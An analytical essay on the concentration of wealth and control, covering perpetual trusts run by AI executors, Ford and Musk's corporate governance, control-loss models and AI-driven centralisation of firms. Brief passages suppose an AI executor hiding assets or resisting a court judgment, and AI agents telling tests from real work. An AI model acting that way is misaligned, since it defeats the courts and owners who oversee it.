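An AI executor would have helped most by clarifying the instructions. It could have asked Thellusson while he was alive whether "eldest" meant the senior branch or the oldest man, and recorded his answer. But the claimants could still have sued, and a judge would have decided what the will meant. An AI executor could also misunderstand the founder from the start. Copying and error correction would then preserve the mistake, and the founder would no longer be alive to notice it.

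Thellusson's will ordered his trustees to buy land, but land's share of the economy later fell. *Pareto and Piketty* (Jones, 2014) reports that rents to landlords averaged around 20 percent of national income in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and that land rents in Britain were down to 2 percent by 1910. A trust that kept buying land would have held a growing part of a shrinking sector. A human trustee might have followed the order and let the fund decline, while an AI executor could have considered why Thellusson wanted the land. It should have bought factories and railways if he wanted his descendants to be powerful, but kept the land if he wanted them to be country gentlemen. Both are reasonable readings of his life, and the more freedom an executor has to depart from the will's text, the more the outcome depends on whether it has understood him correctly.

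The estate would have ended up in Chancery even with better management, because relatives excluded from a fortune will challenge its executor, whether the executor is a person or a machine. Trusts exist because courts enforce them, and a court can order the assets handed over without the executor's agreement. An executor that hid assets or resisted a judgment would be in conflict with the state and would probably lose unless it controlled its own armed force.

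Lawmakers could also act before such a fortune became large. Parliament changed the law in 1800 because of a forecast, when the trust was three years old and had barely grown. It has since relaxed those limits, after the feared estates failed to appear. Today's tolerance of perpetual trusts is therefore weak evidence of how a legislature would treat one that actually grew at 5 percent a year for a century. But Parliament exempted the trust that had caused the alarm, and a founder who set up a trust before a new law might hope for the same treatment.

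### If the owner does not die

Longer human lives would also loosen the limit that lifespan places on an owner's control. A living owner can explain unclear instructions, shift investments out of land when it loses value, and defend the arrangement in court.

A living owner can also change their mind. Christiano notes that people's values shift unpredictably over their lives, and a person who lived for three centuries would have more time to lose interest in business, give the money away or quarrel with a partner. A founder who mainly wants their current goals carried out might therefore trust an AI executor more than their own much older self.

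Politics offers some evidence on how much ageing limits a person's control. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, because most lose power for other reasons first. Business owners are less likely to be overthrown, so an end to ageing could extend their control by more, but they could still lose it through bankruptcy, lawsuits or bad decisions.

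Longer lives could allow longer trusts, because the traditional rule against perpetuities counts 21 years from the death of someone who was alive when the trust took effect. If people lived for 300 years, a trust like Thellusson's could last more than three centuries without any change in the law.

### What the death rate does to concentration

Jones gives a formula that connects these limits to the distribution of wealth. In the simplest version, everyone starts life with the same inheritance and then gets richer relative to the average at a constant rate. The rate is what remains of the return on wealth, *r*, after subtracting the growth of average wealth, *g*, a wealth tax, *τ*, and the fraction of wealth that owners consume each year, *α*. People die at rate *d*, and the population grows at rate *n*. Top-end wealth inequality, *η*, is then

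*η* = (*r* − *g* − *τ* − *α*) / (*n* + *d*)

The numerator is the net growth advantage of existing fortunes. The denominator determines how many people live long enough to benefit from it. The share of people older than *x* years is e^(−(*n*+*d*)*x*), so the number of people falls exponentially with age while wealth rises exponentially. Combining the two gives a Pareto distribution, in which the proportion of people with more than a given amount of wealth falls as a fixed power of that amount. The richest *p* percent then own a share of total wealth equal to (100/*p*)^(*η*−1).

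Suppose fortunes have an advantage of 1 percent a year and the population grows by 0.5 percent. Only the death rate changes between the rows.

| Death rate | Average life | *n* + *d* | *η* | Share of the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 67 years | 2% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.75% | 133 years | 1.25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.5% or less | 200 years or more | 1% or less | 1 or more | no ceiling |

*η* is roughly 0.8 in the United States, where the top 1 percent held 35 to 40 percent of wealth in 2010. Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g* explains that at this value, the richest 0.01 percent own about 16 percent of all wealth. If *η* is 1 or higher, the distribution never stabilizes, and wealth keeps concentrating among fewer people.

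In this model, a dead person's wealth is divided equally among all newborns, so the death rate is also the rate at which fortunes end. Real heirs get far more than an equal share, so a dynasty can behave like one very long-lived person. An AI executor that kept a fortune whole would lower the rate at which fortunes end, even if people lived no longer than they do now.

Reaching extreme concentration this way would still be slow. A fortune that began with a thousandth of the world's wealth and grew 1 percent a year faster than the total would need about 460 years to reach a tenth. If it grew 5 percent a year faster, it would need about 94 years. This faster growth is also an assumption. The fortunes of the ten richest American families of 1918 fell relative to average incomes.

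Jones warns against changing one part of the formula while holding the others fixed. Returns, growth, taxes and spending affect one another, and fortunes cannot forever outgrow an average that they increasingly make up. When Jones works out returns and growth within the model, under standard assumptions about saving, the growth advantage shrinks until it equals population growth, and *η* becomes *n* / (*n* + *d*). Wealth taxes then have no effect on inequality unless the government pays the revenue back to everyone equally. Inequality remains only because newborns outnumber the dead and so start with slightly less than the average. If the population stops growing, inequality disappears, even when *r* is greater than *g*.

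In this version, the top 1 percent hold only about 3, 6 and 10 percent of wealth at the death rates in the table. These shares are far below the actual American figure, partly because the model leaves out differences in luck, skill and inheritance. A lower death rate still raises concentration as long as the population grows, and *η* approaches 1 as the death rate approaches zero.

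## Henry Ford and Elon Musk: how much one person can direct

A founder's company can lose ground long before he dies or needs a successor. From 1919 Henry Ford, his wife and his son owned every share of the Ford Motor Company, and nobody could outvote or dismiss him. Yet under him the company's share of American car production fell from more than half to less than a fifth. Ford kept too many decisions for himself and drove out people who disagreed with him. In 2026 Elon Musk has almost as much control over the rocket and AI company SpaceX, and he also runs the carmaker Tesla, so his companies are a current test of how much one person can attend to.

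### Ford's one-man company

Ford bought out his other shareholders in 1919 for about $106 million. Two of them, the Dodge brothers, had just won a lawsuit that forced him to pay a large dividend with money he wanted to spend on expansion. After the purchase he had no outside shareholders to answer to. His son Edsel held the title of president, but Ford overruled him whenever he liked.

The company depended on one car, the Model T. Ford introduced it in 1908 at $850 and cut the price to as little as $260 by the mid-1920s, mostly by making the same car in enormous numbers. By then many Americans already owned a car and wanted a more comfortable one. General Motors (GM) offered a choice of models and had been lending customers the money to buy its cars since 1919. Ernest Kanzler, an executive and Edsel's brother-in-law, urged Ford in a January 1926 memo to replace the Model T. Kanzler was out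 of the company within the year. Falling sales made Ford end production anyway in May 1927, with no successor ready, and his main assembly lines stood idle for months.

Some of the people Ford lost went to work for his rival. William Knudsen, who had set up many of Ford's assembly plants, left in 1921 and was soon running GM's Chevrolet division, which outsold Ford in 1927. The two companies' approximate shares of American car sales show how far their positions changed:

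| | 1921 | 1925 | 1929 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 56% | 40% | 31% | 19% |
| General Motors | 13% | 20% | 32% | 48% |

Ford's personal rule explains only part of this. Richer customers and a growing supply of used cars would have hurt the Model T under any management, and the same stubbornness had earlier made the car a success. But a company with outside shareholders or a strong board would probably have changed course sooner. Ford's wealth let him persist, and the company still had several hundred million dollars in cash at the end of the Second World War.

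Edsel died in 1943, and Ford, aged 79 and in poor health, made himself president again. Much of the real power passed to Harry Bennett, who ran the company's private security force. Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, became president in September 1945, reportedly after Edsel's widow threatened to sell her shares.

Henry Ford II was 28 when he became president. By common accounts the company was losing close to $10 million a month, and its managers did not reliably know what their cars cost to make. According to a much-repeated story, one department estimated its unpaid bills by weighing them. Ford dismissed Bennett and sold a Brazilian rubber plantation that had lost some $20 million and that his grandfather had never visited. He then hired Ernest Breech, a former GM executive, to reorganise the company along GM's lines.

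### What Alfred Sloan gave up

General Motors had been a one-man company too. William Durant founded it in 1908, expanded it by buying other carmakers and ran it largely on instinct. When demand collapsed in 1920, GM's divisions were holding far more materials than they could use, because nobody at the centre controlled their spending. Durant lost the company, and Pierre du Pont, whose family's chemical firm was a large shareholder, became president. He adopted a plan for organising the company written by Alfred Sloan, an executive who had joined GM with its parts business. Sloan became president in 1923.

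Under Sloan's plan, each division had a manager responsible for designing, making and selling its cars. The head office decided which price range each division would serve, set financial targets and approved large investments. It compared the divisions by their return on capital, which is profit per dollar of sales multiplied by sales per dollar of capital. A division that earned 10 cents on each dollar of sales and sold $2 of cars per dollar of capital returned 20 percent. So Sloan could judge whether Cadillac should get more money than Chevrolet without knowing how to build either car. From the mid-1920s, dealers also reported their sales every ten days, so the head office could cut production before unsold cars piled up.

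This arrangement reduced the personal control of GM's leaders. In the early 1920s du Pont and GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, wanted the company to adopt an air-cooled engine. The division managers doubted that it would work and resisted. Chevrolet built a few hundred cars with the engine, which performed badly, and GM recalled them in 1923. The managers were right about that engine, but they could have obstructed a good one in the same way. Unlike Ford, Sloan also answered to a finance committee and large shareholders. He ended up directing a much larger business than Ford's but made far fewer of its decisions.

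GM's success doesn't prove that its structure was best. Studies disagree about how well firms with such divisions perform, according to *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration*, Pollock's reading notes on industrial economics. Pollock also mentions difficulties at GM since at least the 1940s that may have come from a rigid organisation. GM still sold roughly half of American cars in the 1950s, so any such rigidity was slow to end its lead.

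### Williamson's model of control loss

Even an owner who delegates willingly gets only part of what they want. *Control loss* is the part of a leader's intention that is lost as orders and reports pass through the layers of an organisation. The economist Oliver Williamson used it to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In the model from his 1967 paper, *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, each layer carries out only a fraction *α* of what the layer above intended. Some of the rest is lost because people misunderstand their orders, and some because they pursue their own aims.

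If each step preserves a fraction *α* of the leader's intention, then *α*ⁿ of it reaches the workers at the bottom after *n* steps. The fractions multiply, as they do when a fortune passes through successors. Over five steps, 59 percent of the intention survives if each step preserves 90 percent, and 95 percent survives if each preserves 99 percent.

This limits the size of the firm because costs grow faster than useful output. If every manager supervises *s* people, a firm with *n* steps has *s*ⁿ workers at the bottom, but their useful output is only (*αs*)ⁿ. Each extra step multiplies the wage bill by about *s* but useful output by *αs*. Eventually a worker's useful output no longer covers the worker's wage and a share of the managers' pay.

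A hypothetical firm shows how sensitive the limit is. Each manager supervises seven people and earns 50 percent more than they do. A worker who did exactly what the leader wanted would bring in twice the worker's wage, after costs other than pay. Managers' pay adds about 27 percent to the total spent on workers' wages, so the firm makes money only if workers carry out at least 64 percent of what the leader wants (1.27 divided by 2).

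| Preserved at each step | Most steps at a profit | Workers at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 2,401 |
| 95% | 8 | 5.8 million |
| 99% | 44 | far more than the world's population |

In this example, control loss stops being a practical limit somewhere between 95 and 97 percent. At 97 percent, the firm could employ everyone in the world and still make money on each worker. Real firms would meet other limits first. The calculation assumes the firm can sell any amount at the same price, but a firm that large would produce so much that its prices would fall.

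An obedient AI workforce would mainly raise *α*, because agents that understood their instructions and had no aims of their own would lose little of the leader's intention at each step. AI might also let each manager supervise more workers, so fewer steps would be needed. Suppose 90 percent of the leader's intention survives each step. With seven people under each manager, it takes seven steps to reach about 800,000 workers, and 48 percent survives. With a hundred under each manager, it takes three steps to reach a million workers, and 73 percent survives. So AI could raise the limit on how much one person can direct even if agents followed instructions no better than people do.

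Later work has questioned how strict the limit is. *α* depends on how managers supervise, and the height of a hierarchy need not limit a firm's size if workers can't tell when they are being checked. An owner could test AI agents constantly, which would help as long as the agents couldn't tell tests from real work. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used simulated firms with 3 to 11 levels to compare remedies such as mentoring and a second chain of command. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let the quality of communication change over time and conclude that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. Their result rests on simulation, though, and many large firms have lasted a century.

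The limit has also risen in practice. Canbäck observed in a 2002 doctoral thesis that no business in the United States had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Amazon now has about 1.5 million workers, although nobody has shown how much of that growth came from better control.

Henry Ford's decision to keep making the Model T was the company's problem in 1926. Control loss does not explain it, because the company carried out his wishes faithfully. The subordinates who disagreed with him had information he needed, and with a perfectly obedient workforce he would have made the same mistake on a larger scale. AI advisers could have helped if they had told him about the used-car market and he had believed them. But he could have ignored an AI's report as easily as he ignored Kanzler's memo.

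### Musk's companies and his wealth

SpaceX took over Musk's AI company xAI on February 2, 2026, and now has three divisions. One launches rockets, one provides internet access through the Starlink satellites, and one contains the Grok AI models and the social network X. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He is also chief executive of Tesla and a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company.

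SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk's stake was then worth about $866 billion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world’s first trillionaire* (2026). His total wealth was $1.04 trillion on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). That is about 3.2 percent of American output for 2026, compared with 2 percent for Rockefeller in 1918.

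Estimates of Musk's wealth are unstable. His wealth rose by $65 billion on October 5 alone, more than three times SpaceX's revenue for all of 2025. Two months earlier, when he directed much the same factories and satellites, Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate of $783 billion, or 2.4 percent of American output.

Musk's companies account for a much smaller share of production than his wealth suggests. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025 and Tesla about $95 billion. Their combined revenue equals a little under 0.1 percent of world output, and their value added must be lower still. At the offering price of $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about 95 times its 2025 revenue, so most of Musk's fortune depends on what investors expect the company to do later. Musk expects SpaceX's revenue to reach a trillion dollars by 2030, which would equal about 0.8 percent of the world's present output.

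### Votes, shares and the power to dismiss

Some SpaceX shares carry ten votes and others carry one, as at Meta. According to the prospectus SpaceX filed before the sale, Musk has 82.4 percent of the votes. Its share counts imply that he owns about 40 percent of the company, excluding shares he has not yet earned. Holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive. He has 91.6 percent of those shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

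Musk can even vote shares he has not yet earned. SpaceX has granted him 1.3 billion ten-vote shares that become his only if the company meets extraordinary goals, which for most of the shares include a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. All other holders together have only about 477 million ten-vote shares. Musk could therefore sell every share he has already earned and still choose most of the board, as long as he kept his job and the unearned shares. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn that he could cash out this way, which would leave him with less reason to care about the other shareholders' returns.

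Those shareholders can do little about it. To sue a director on the company's behalf, they need at least 3 percent of the shares, which cost about $53 billion at the offering price. The Dodge brothers owned 10 percent of Ford Motor Company, and after they won in court, Henry Ford had to spend a fortune to buy them out. Musk has kept nearly as much freedom as Ford gained from that buyout, while still raising money from outside investors.

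Musk has far less than half the votes at Tesla and had complained that this was too little, Semafor notes. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give him up to 12 percent of the company's voting shares over ten years. The two main firms that advise shareholders on voting both opposed it, but more than 75 percent of votes cast were in favour, according to the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners. To earn the full award, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value from about $1 trillion to $8.5 trillion. Asianet Newsable reports that Tesla has already issued the shares, but a proxy votes them for now, so they don't yet add to his control.

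### What Musk decides and what his managers decide

Nobody outside these companies has a full record of who makes which decisions, but SpaceX's filings and public statements give a rough picture. Musk decides where most of the money goes. According to the investment site The Primer Desk, SpaceX's quarterly report identifies the chief executive as the person who allocates capital among the three divisions. In 2025, Starlink's division made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the AI division lost $6.4 billion. The accounts include xAI as if SpaceX had already owned it. The AI division accounted for 61 percent of capital spending that year and 76 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

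Musk also controls who runs SpaceX under him. Before the listing, he had the main say over other executives' pay and personally set the salary of its president, Gwynne Shotwell.

Shotwell has been SpaceX's president and chief operating officer since 2008, and Bret Johnsen has been its chief financial officer since 2011. They have run operations and finance through most of the company's growth, including the months when Musk was busy elsewhere. The company pays to keep them, and Shotwell's 2025 pay was $85.8 million, nearly all in stock options that she earns gradually by staying. Neither has a fixed-term contract, so SpaceX depends on their willingness to stay as well as on Musk's.

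This division of work resembles Sloan's head office more than Ford's company, because one person allocates capital between divisions and experienced managers run them. But Sloan had to persuade a committee before moving large sums, while Musk can choose most of the directors who review his decisions.

Musk has also tried to reduce control loss by telling Tesla's employees to speak directly to whoever can solve a problem, without going through the chain of command. In Williamson's model, each layer he skips removes a step where control is lost. But his own conversations take time, and Tesla has more than 100,000 employees, so he can speak directly with very few of them.

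### Has divided attention hurt the companies?

SpaceX warns investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk and that he "does not devote his full time and attention to our businesses". It has no life insurance on him and says that finding a successor could be slow. Such warnings are weak evidence of harm, since companies list risks broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Tesla's board has shown more concern. Tesla told shareholders that the 2025 award was designed to keep Musk's "time, energy and considerable talents" on the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that Tesla had never required him to limit his outside work. He spent long periods away from Tesla while buying Twitter, now X, and later while leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

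Tesla's sales also fell in those years. It delivered 1.81 million cars in 2023, 1.79 million in 2024 and about 1.64 million in 2025. Musk's absence may have contributed, but the decline has other possible causes. Chinese carmakers became much stronger, the American tax credit for electric cars ended in September 2025, and some buyers avoided Tesla because they disliked his politics. His political work may have driven away customers even if Tesla didn't need the time he spent on it.

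SpaceX is the main evidence on the other side. From 2023 to 2025, its annual launches rose from 98 to 170, and Starlink's subscribers rose from 2.3 million to 8.9 million. Revenue grew 33 percent in 2025, the year Musk worked for the government. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 91.9 percent higher than a year earlier.

Investors were still unhappy with those results. Capital spending had risen more than sixfold to $18.4 billion, more than twice the quarter's revenue, and the shares fell as much as 11 percent, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Investors worried about where Musk was putting the money, a separate issue from whether he gave the company enough time. By October the shares had recovered much of the loss.

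On balance, the evidence doesn't show that Musk's divided attention has seriously harmed SpaceX, and at Tesla its effect can't be separated from those of other factors. SpaceX's record may only show that a company with good managers needs little of its owner's time for daily operations. It is less informative about the largest decisions, such as spending most of the company's capital on AI, because those depend on Musk's own judgement and their results will take years to appear.

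Tesla and SpaceX are also competing for Musk's time. Both have promised him enormous awards that he can collect only if he keeps working for them. Tesla's award may have increased his interest in the company, but it didn't stop him from taking on more work elsewhere. Three months after shareholders approved it, he merged xAI into SpaceX, and four months after that he took SpaceX public.

### Who would take over

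Musk was 54 when SpaceX went public. If he died, his ten-vote shares might keep their extra votes. Such shares normally become one-vote shares when a holder sells them, but the company's charter exempts transfers to family members and for estate planning. Control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of the trusts that hold his shares, and Bebchuk and Kastiel note that SpaceX has not named those people. The extra votes have no end date, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked SpaceX in a letter to end them after a limited time (CII 2026).

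Tesla has gone further in planning for a successor. Musk's award has twelve parts, and he can't earn the last two without developing a succession plan, according to Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). InsideEVs quotes Tesla as calling his input "critical" to that plan. The condition is weak, however, because Musk could earn the other ten parts without planning for a successor, and the last two also require the highest market values, several times what Tesla is worth today. SpaceX lists no such condition for its awards.

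The Ford family also separated votes from ownership. When Edsel and Henry Ford died, most of the company's shares went to the Ford Foundation as nonvoting stock, which saved the family a huge tax bill and left it in control. That control gave Henry Ford II the power to repair the company, but to do so he had to let Breech and other professional managers make many of the decisions his grandfather had insisted on making himself.

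## The Brynjolfsson-Hitzig model: whether AI lets a head office direct more

Economists have long thought that the head of a large business has to leave many decisions to others, as Henry Ford II did, because the people who do the work know things their superiors don't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could give a head office enough knowledge and capacity to make many more of these decisions itself. They expect this to lead to larger firms and more concentrated industries. But their model treats the head office as a single decision-maker, so it doesn't address whether any one person would gain this control.

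### Why decisions stayed local

The argument starts from Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was answering economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. He replied that nobody could give the board that information. Experts might collect scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics omit such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

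That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied that information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere use less. They don't have to know why tin became scarce, and nobody has to order them to cut back.

Hayek was writing about governments, but a large company faces the same problem, since it too replaces prices with orders among its own departments.

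The economist Herbert Simon added a second difficulty in the 1950s. Even if someone collected all the relevant knowledge, a single person could think through only a little of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second.

AI could overcome one of these difficulties without overcoming the other. For example, a chain of shops might record every sale but have nobody at headquarters who could use the records.

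### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has three parties, a headquarters and the managers of two cafés. They first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort or money in the business, for instance by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds. Contracts are *incomplete*, meaning the parties cannot write down in advance everything each should do. The owner of a café therefore decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover.

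Ownership also affects how hard people work. A manager who owns her café could run it without headquarters, so she can bargain for a larger share of the proceeds. She invests more because she expects to keep more. If headquarters owns the café, she can't run it on her own, which weakens her bargaining position.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use two numbers to compare these cases. The *coordination multiplier*, *λ*, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. *Local autonomy*, *α*, is the extra output she could produce without headquarters, as a fraction from 0 to 1 of the extra output she could produce working with it in her own café.

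The parties split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they add across the six orders in which the three could join the business. A manager joins last in two of these orders, after headquarters but before the other manager in one, and before headquarters in the other three. In those three, she adds only what she can produce alone, because the two managers can't run anything together without headquarters.

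Let *v* be what her extra effort adds when she and headquarters run one café. Her reward for that effort, leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, is

- *λv*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if she owns her own café

The first is larger when *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. With local autonomy of 0.2, this means coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. The paper's first proposition is therefore that if the inequality holds, all three invest more under central ownership and the business produces more.

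The second proposition expresses Hayek's argument in the model. Suppose a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot hand over. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when only the first manager cooperates, because nobody present can run it. The manager's reward under central ownership therefore loses the multiplier and falls to *v*/6. She still does better as an owner, because she keeps her fallback. Local ownership is therefore better, however valuable coordination might have been.

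AI could reverse this result. If it can capture the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood from sales data, cameras and transcripts, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens, and the first proposition applies again.

### What happens when headquarters can process more

The third proposition adds Simon's limit. There are now *N* cafés, and headquarters can process only *K* of them, which makes *K* a measure of the attention limit. Central ownership brings the gains from coordination only for the cafés that headquarters processes. If the managers are all alike, it is sure to produce more when

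*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafés with local autonomy of 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as headquarters becomes more capable.

| Cafés headquarters can process | Central ownership is sure to win if *λ* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Few businesses could make a manager's effort 12 times as productive by coordinating it with others, but a gain of 20 percent seems achievable for many chains. The headquarters' capacity matters much more here than the managers' autonomy, since the threshold for a headquarters that can process 10 cafés would still be 10 even if managers could produce nothing on their own.

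These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even where they fail. If *λ* is 5 and headquarters can process 10 cafés, we can't determine from the formula which arrangement is better. Central ownership could produce more if headquarters' own investments, such as a better supply system, were valuable enough. We therefore can't use the table to determine when firms would begin to centralise.

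The thresholds also depend on the assumption that headquarters owns either every café or none. If it owns a café whose information it can't process, the manager's effort earns her nothing when she works with headquarters alone. A real chain that could oversee ten cafés would probably own ten and let franchisees own the other ninety. As its capacity rose, it would then take over a few more cafés at a time.

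Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate *λ* or *α* for any real industry, but they give reasons to think *K* is rising. By 2025, AI models could read hundreds of pages at once, in some cases a couple of thousand, and look up more facts in large databases as needed.

### Cookies, Walmart and American retail

The clearest evidence that computers can move decisions to the centre comes from the 1980s. Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops, built a system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, so headquarters could see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that generated each store's replenishment orders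 automatically. Central managers, rather than store managers, chose what each store would stock.

Ownership of American retail became more concentrated over the same decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. They also cite research, some of it Brynjolfsson's own, which found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow much more in sales than in staff.

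This supports the idea that easier access to information favours central control, but it is weak evidence about AI. Most of these changes happened before language models existed, and the paper's one example of a language model running a business is a small online shop that failed to make a profit. The concentration figures also measure sales, not who makes the decisions. A chain can grow because it buys more cheaply or because private equity firms pay for acquisitions, without reducing its store managers' freedom to decide. Only the Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases show decisions moving to headquarters.

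### What could keep decisions local

Some knowledge is hard to record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention physical skills, the ability to read a face, unusual personal tastes and knowledge of rare cases, such as a disease that a radiologist sees once in a career. AI trained on past records has few examples of rare cases to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's advantage over AI in these cases to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples.

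Distance limits central control even if AI does all the work. Trading firms place their computers next to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars has to act before instructions from Earth could arrive. Unreliable connections cause similar problems. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), teams of language models defended an area against intruders while communicating over a network that the researchers could degrade. Degrading the network hurt the team under a single commander most and the team that decided by consensus least.

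Contracts between AI agents would also be incomplete, because the agents could not foresee every situation and each new agent would add situations for the others to deal with. The person or agent closest to an unexpected event may need authority to handle it.

Laws and personal preferences could also keep people in charge. Merger rules can stop a firm from buying its rivals, privacy rules can stop it from pooling data, and licensing rules require human pilots and doctors. Many people would want a human judge or therapist even if a machine did the job just as well.

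These exceptions might cover a large part of today's economy, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect them to cover less as AI improves. In the published abstract, they write that powerful AI "can shift" control to the centre, which is a little more cautious than "shifts" in the September 2025 draft.

A different objection is that AI helps small businesses too. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published comment on the paper, points out that much valuable knowledge is already at headquarters. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while the local manager often follows a manual. AI could give an independent café owner the same skills in forecasting demand and managing stock, so she would have less reason to join a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but think the centre keeps an advantage where coordination matters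 a lot.

Goldfarb's objection is strongest if capable AI remains widely available. He notes that the paper gives no specific reason why it wouldn't, and that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024. But even with AI as good as Walmart's, a café owner wouldn't have Walmart's sales records, so she might be less able to predict which products are about to sell.

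### Patel's fully automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel imagines much greater centralisation in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). In his scenario, Google could make as many copies as it liked of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, set each product's strategy and answer every customer. A central copy, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the others saw. Patel suggests Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central copy, about three quarters of its parent company's most recent annual profit.

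In the café model, such a firm could record all local knowledge and process the information from every café. It would also have very little of the control loss Williamson described. Patel is only "25% sure" that automated firms will roughly work this way.

Patel then asks why such a firm would need other firms. According to the economist Ronald Coase, companies exist because using the market is costly. A manager who already employs a designer doesn't have to find one, agree a price and write a contract for every job. If AI makes it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm, firms should grow. Patel still doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need the outside test of profit and loss, and a company that grows too large may drift away from what customers want.

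AI also makes it cheaper for firms to buy from outside suppliers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to do much of the work of finding suppliers, comparing prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers. Firms would then have less reason to do everything themselves. Whether they do more or less in-house depends on whether AI cuts the cost of coordinating work inside the firm by more than it cuts the cost of buying from outside. Agents within a firm can share everything they know, but an agent dealing with a supplier has to guard its employer's secrets. AI may therefore lead firms to keep secret or closely linked work in-house and buy standard goods and services from outside.

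### Do groups of AI agents lose accuracy as they grow?

Patel assumes that copies of one AI would share what they learn with "approximately no miscommunication". Researchers have tested today's agents on this, and the results vary widely with the task.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, a team of independent agents did 70 percent worse. Teams did best when their work was checked. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents under a central coordinator. This gives some support for having a head office, at least to check work.

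Larger groups have more trouble when each agent holds a different part of the information, which is the situation Hayek described. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents and asked them for an answer that depended on all of it. On simple tasks, such as finding the largest number, the best model succeeded more than 40 percent of the time with 100 agents. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list spread across the whole group, no group of 50 or more succeeded. The agents often obtained the facts they needed but failed to combine them correctly, which is closer to Simon's problem than to Hayek's. The test was stricter than a company would need, because every agent had to reach the full answer, while a head office needs only one correct copy.

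Adding agents can also improve performance up to a point and then reduce it. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one model's score on abstract algebra rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), most models completed more tasks in total but less efficiently when the group doubled from 10 agents to 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent.

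Being identical helps copies less than one might expect. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of a model could coordinate without communicating if they knew they were copies. Pairs often could, especially when both had to choose the same action, but larger teams were far less reliable. Patel's copies would face an easier task because they could talk to one another.

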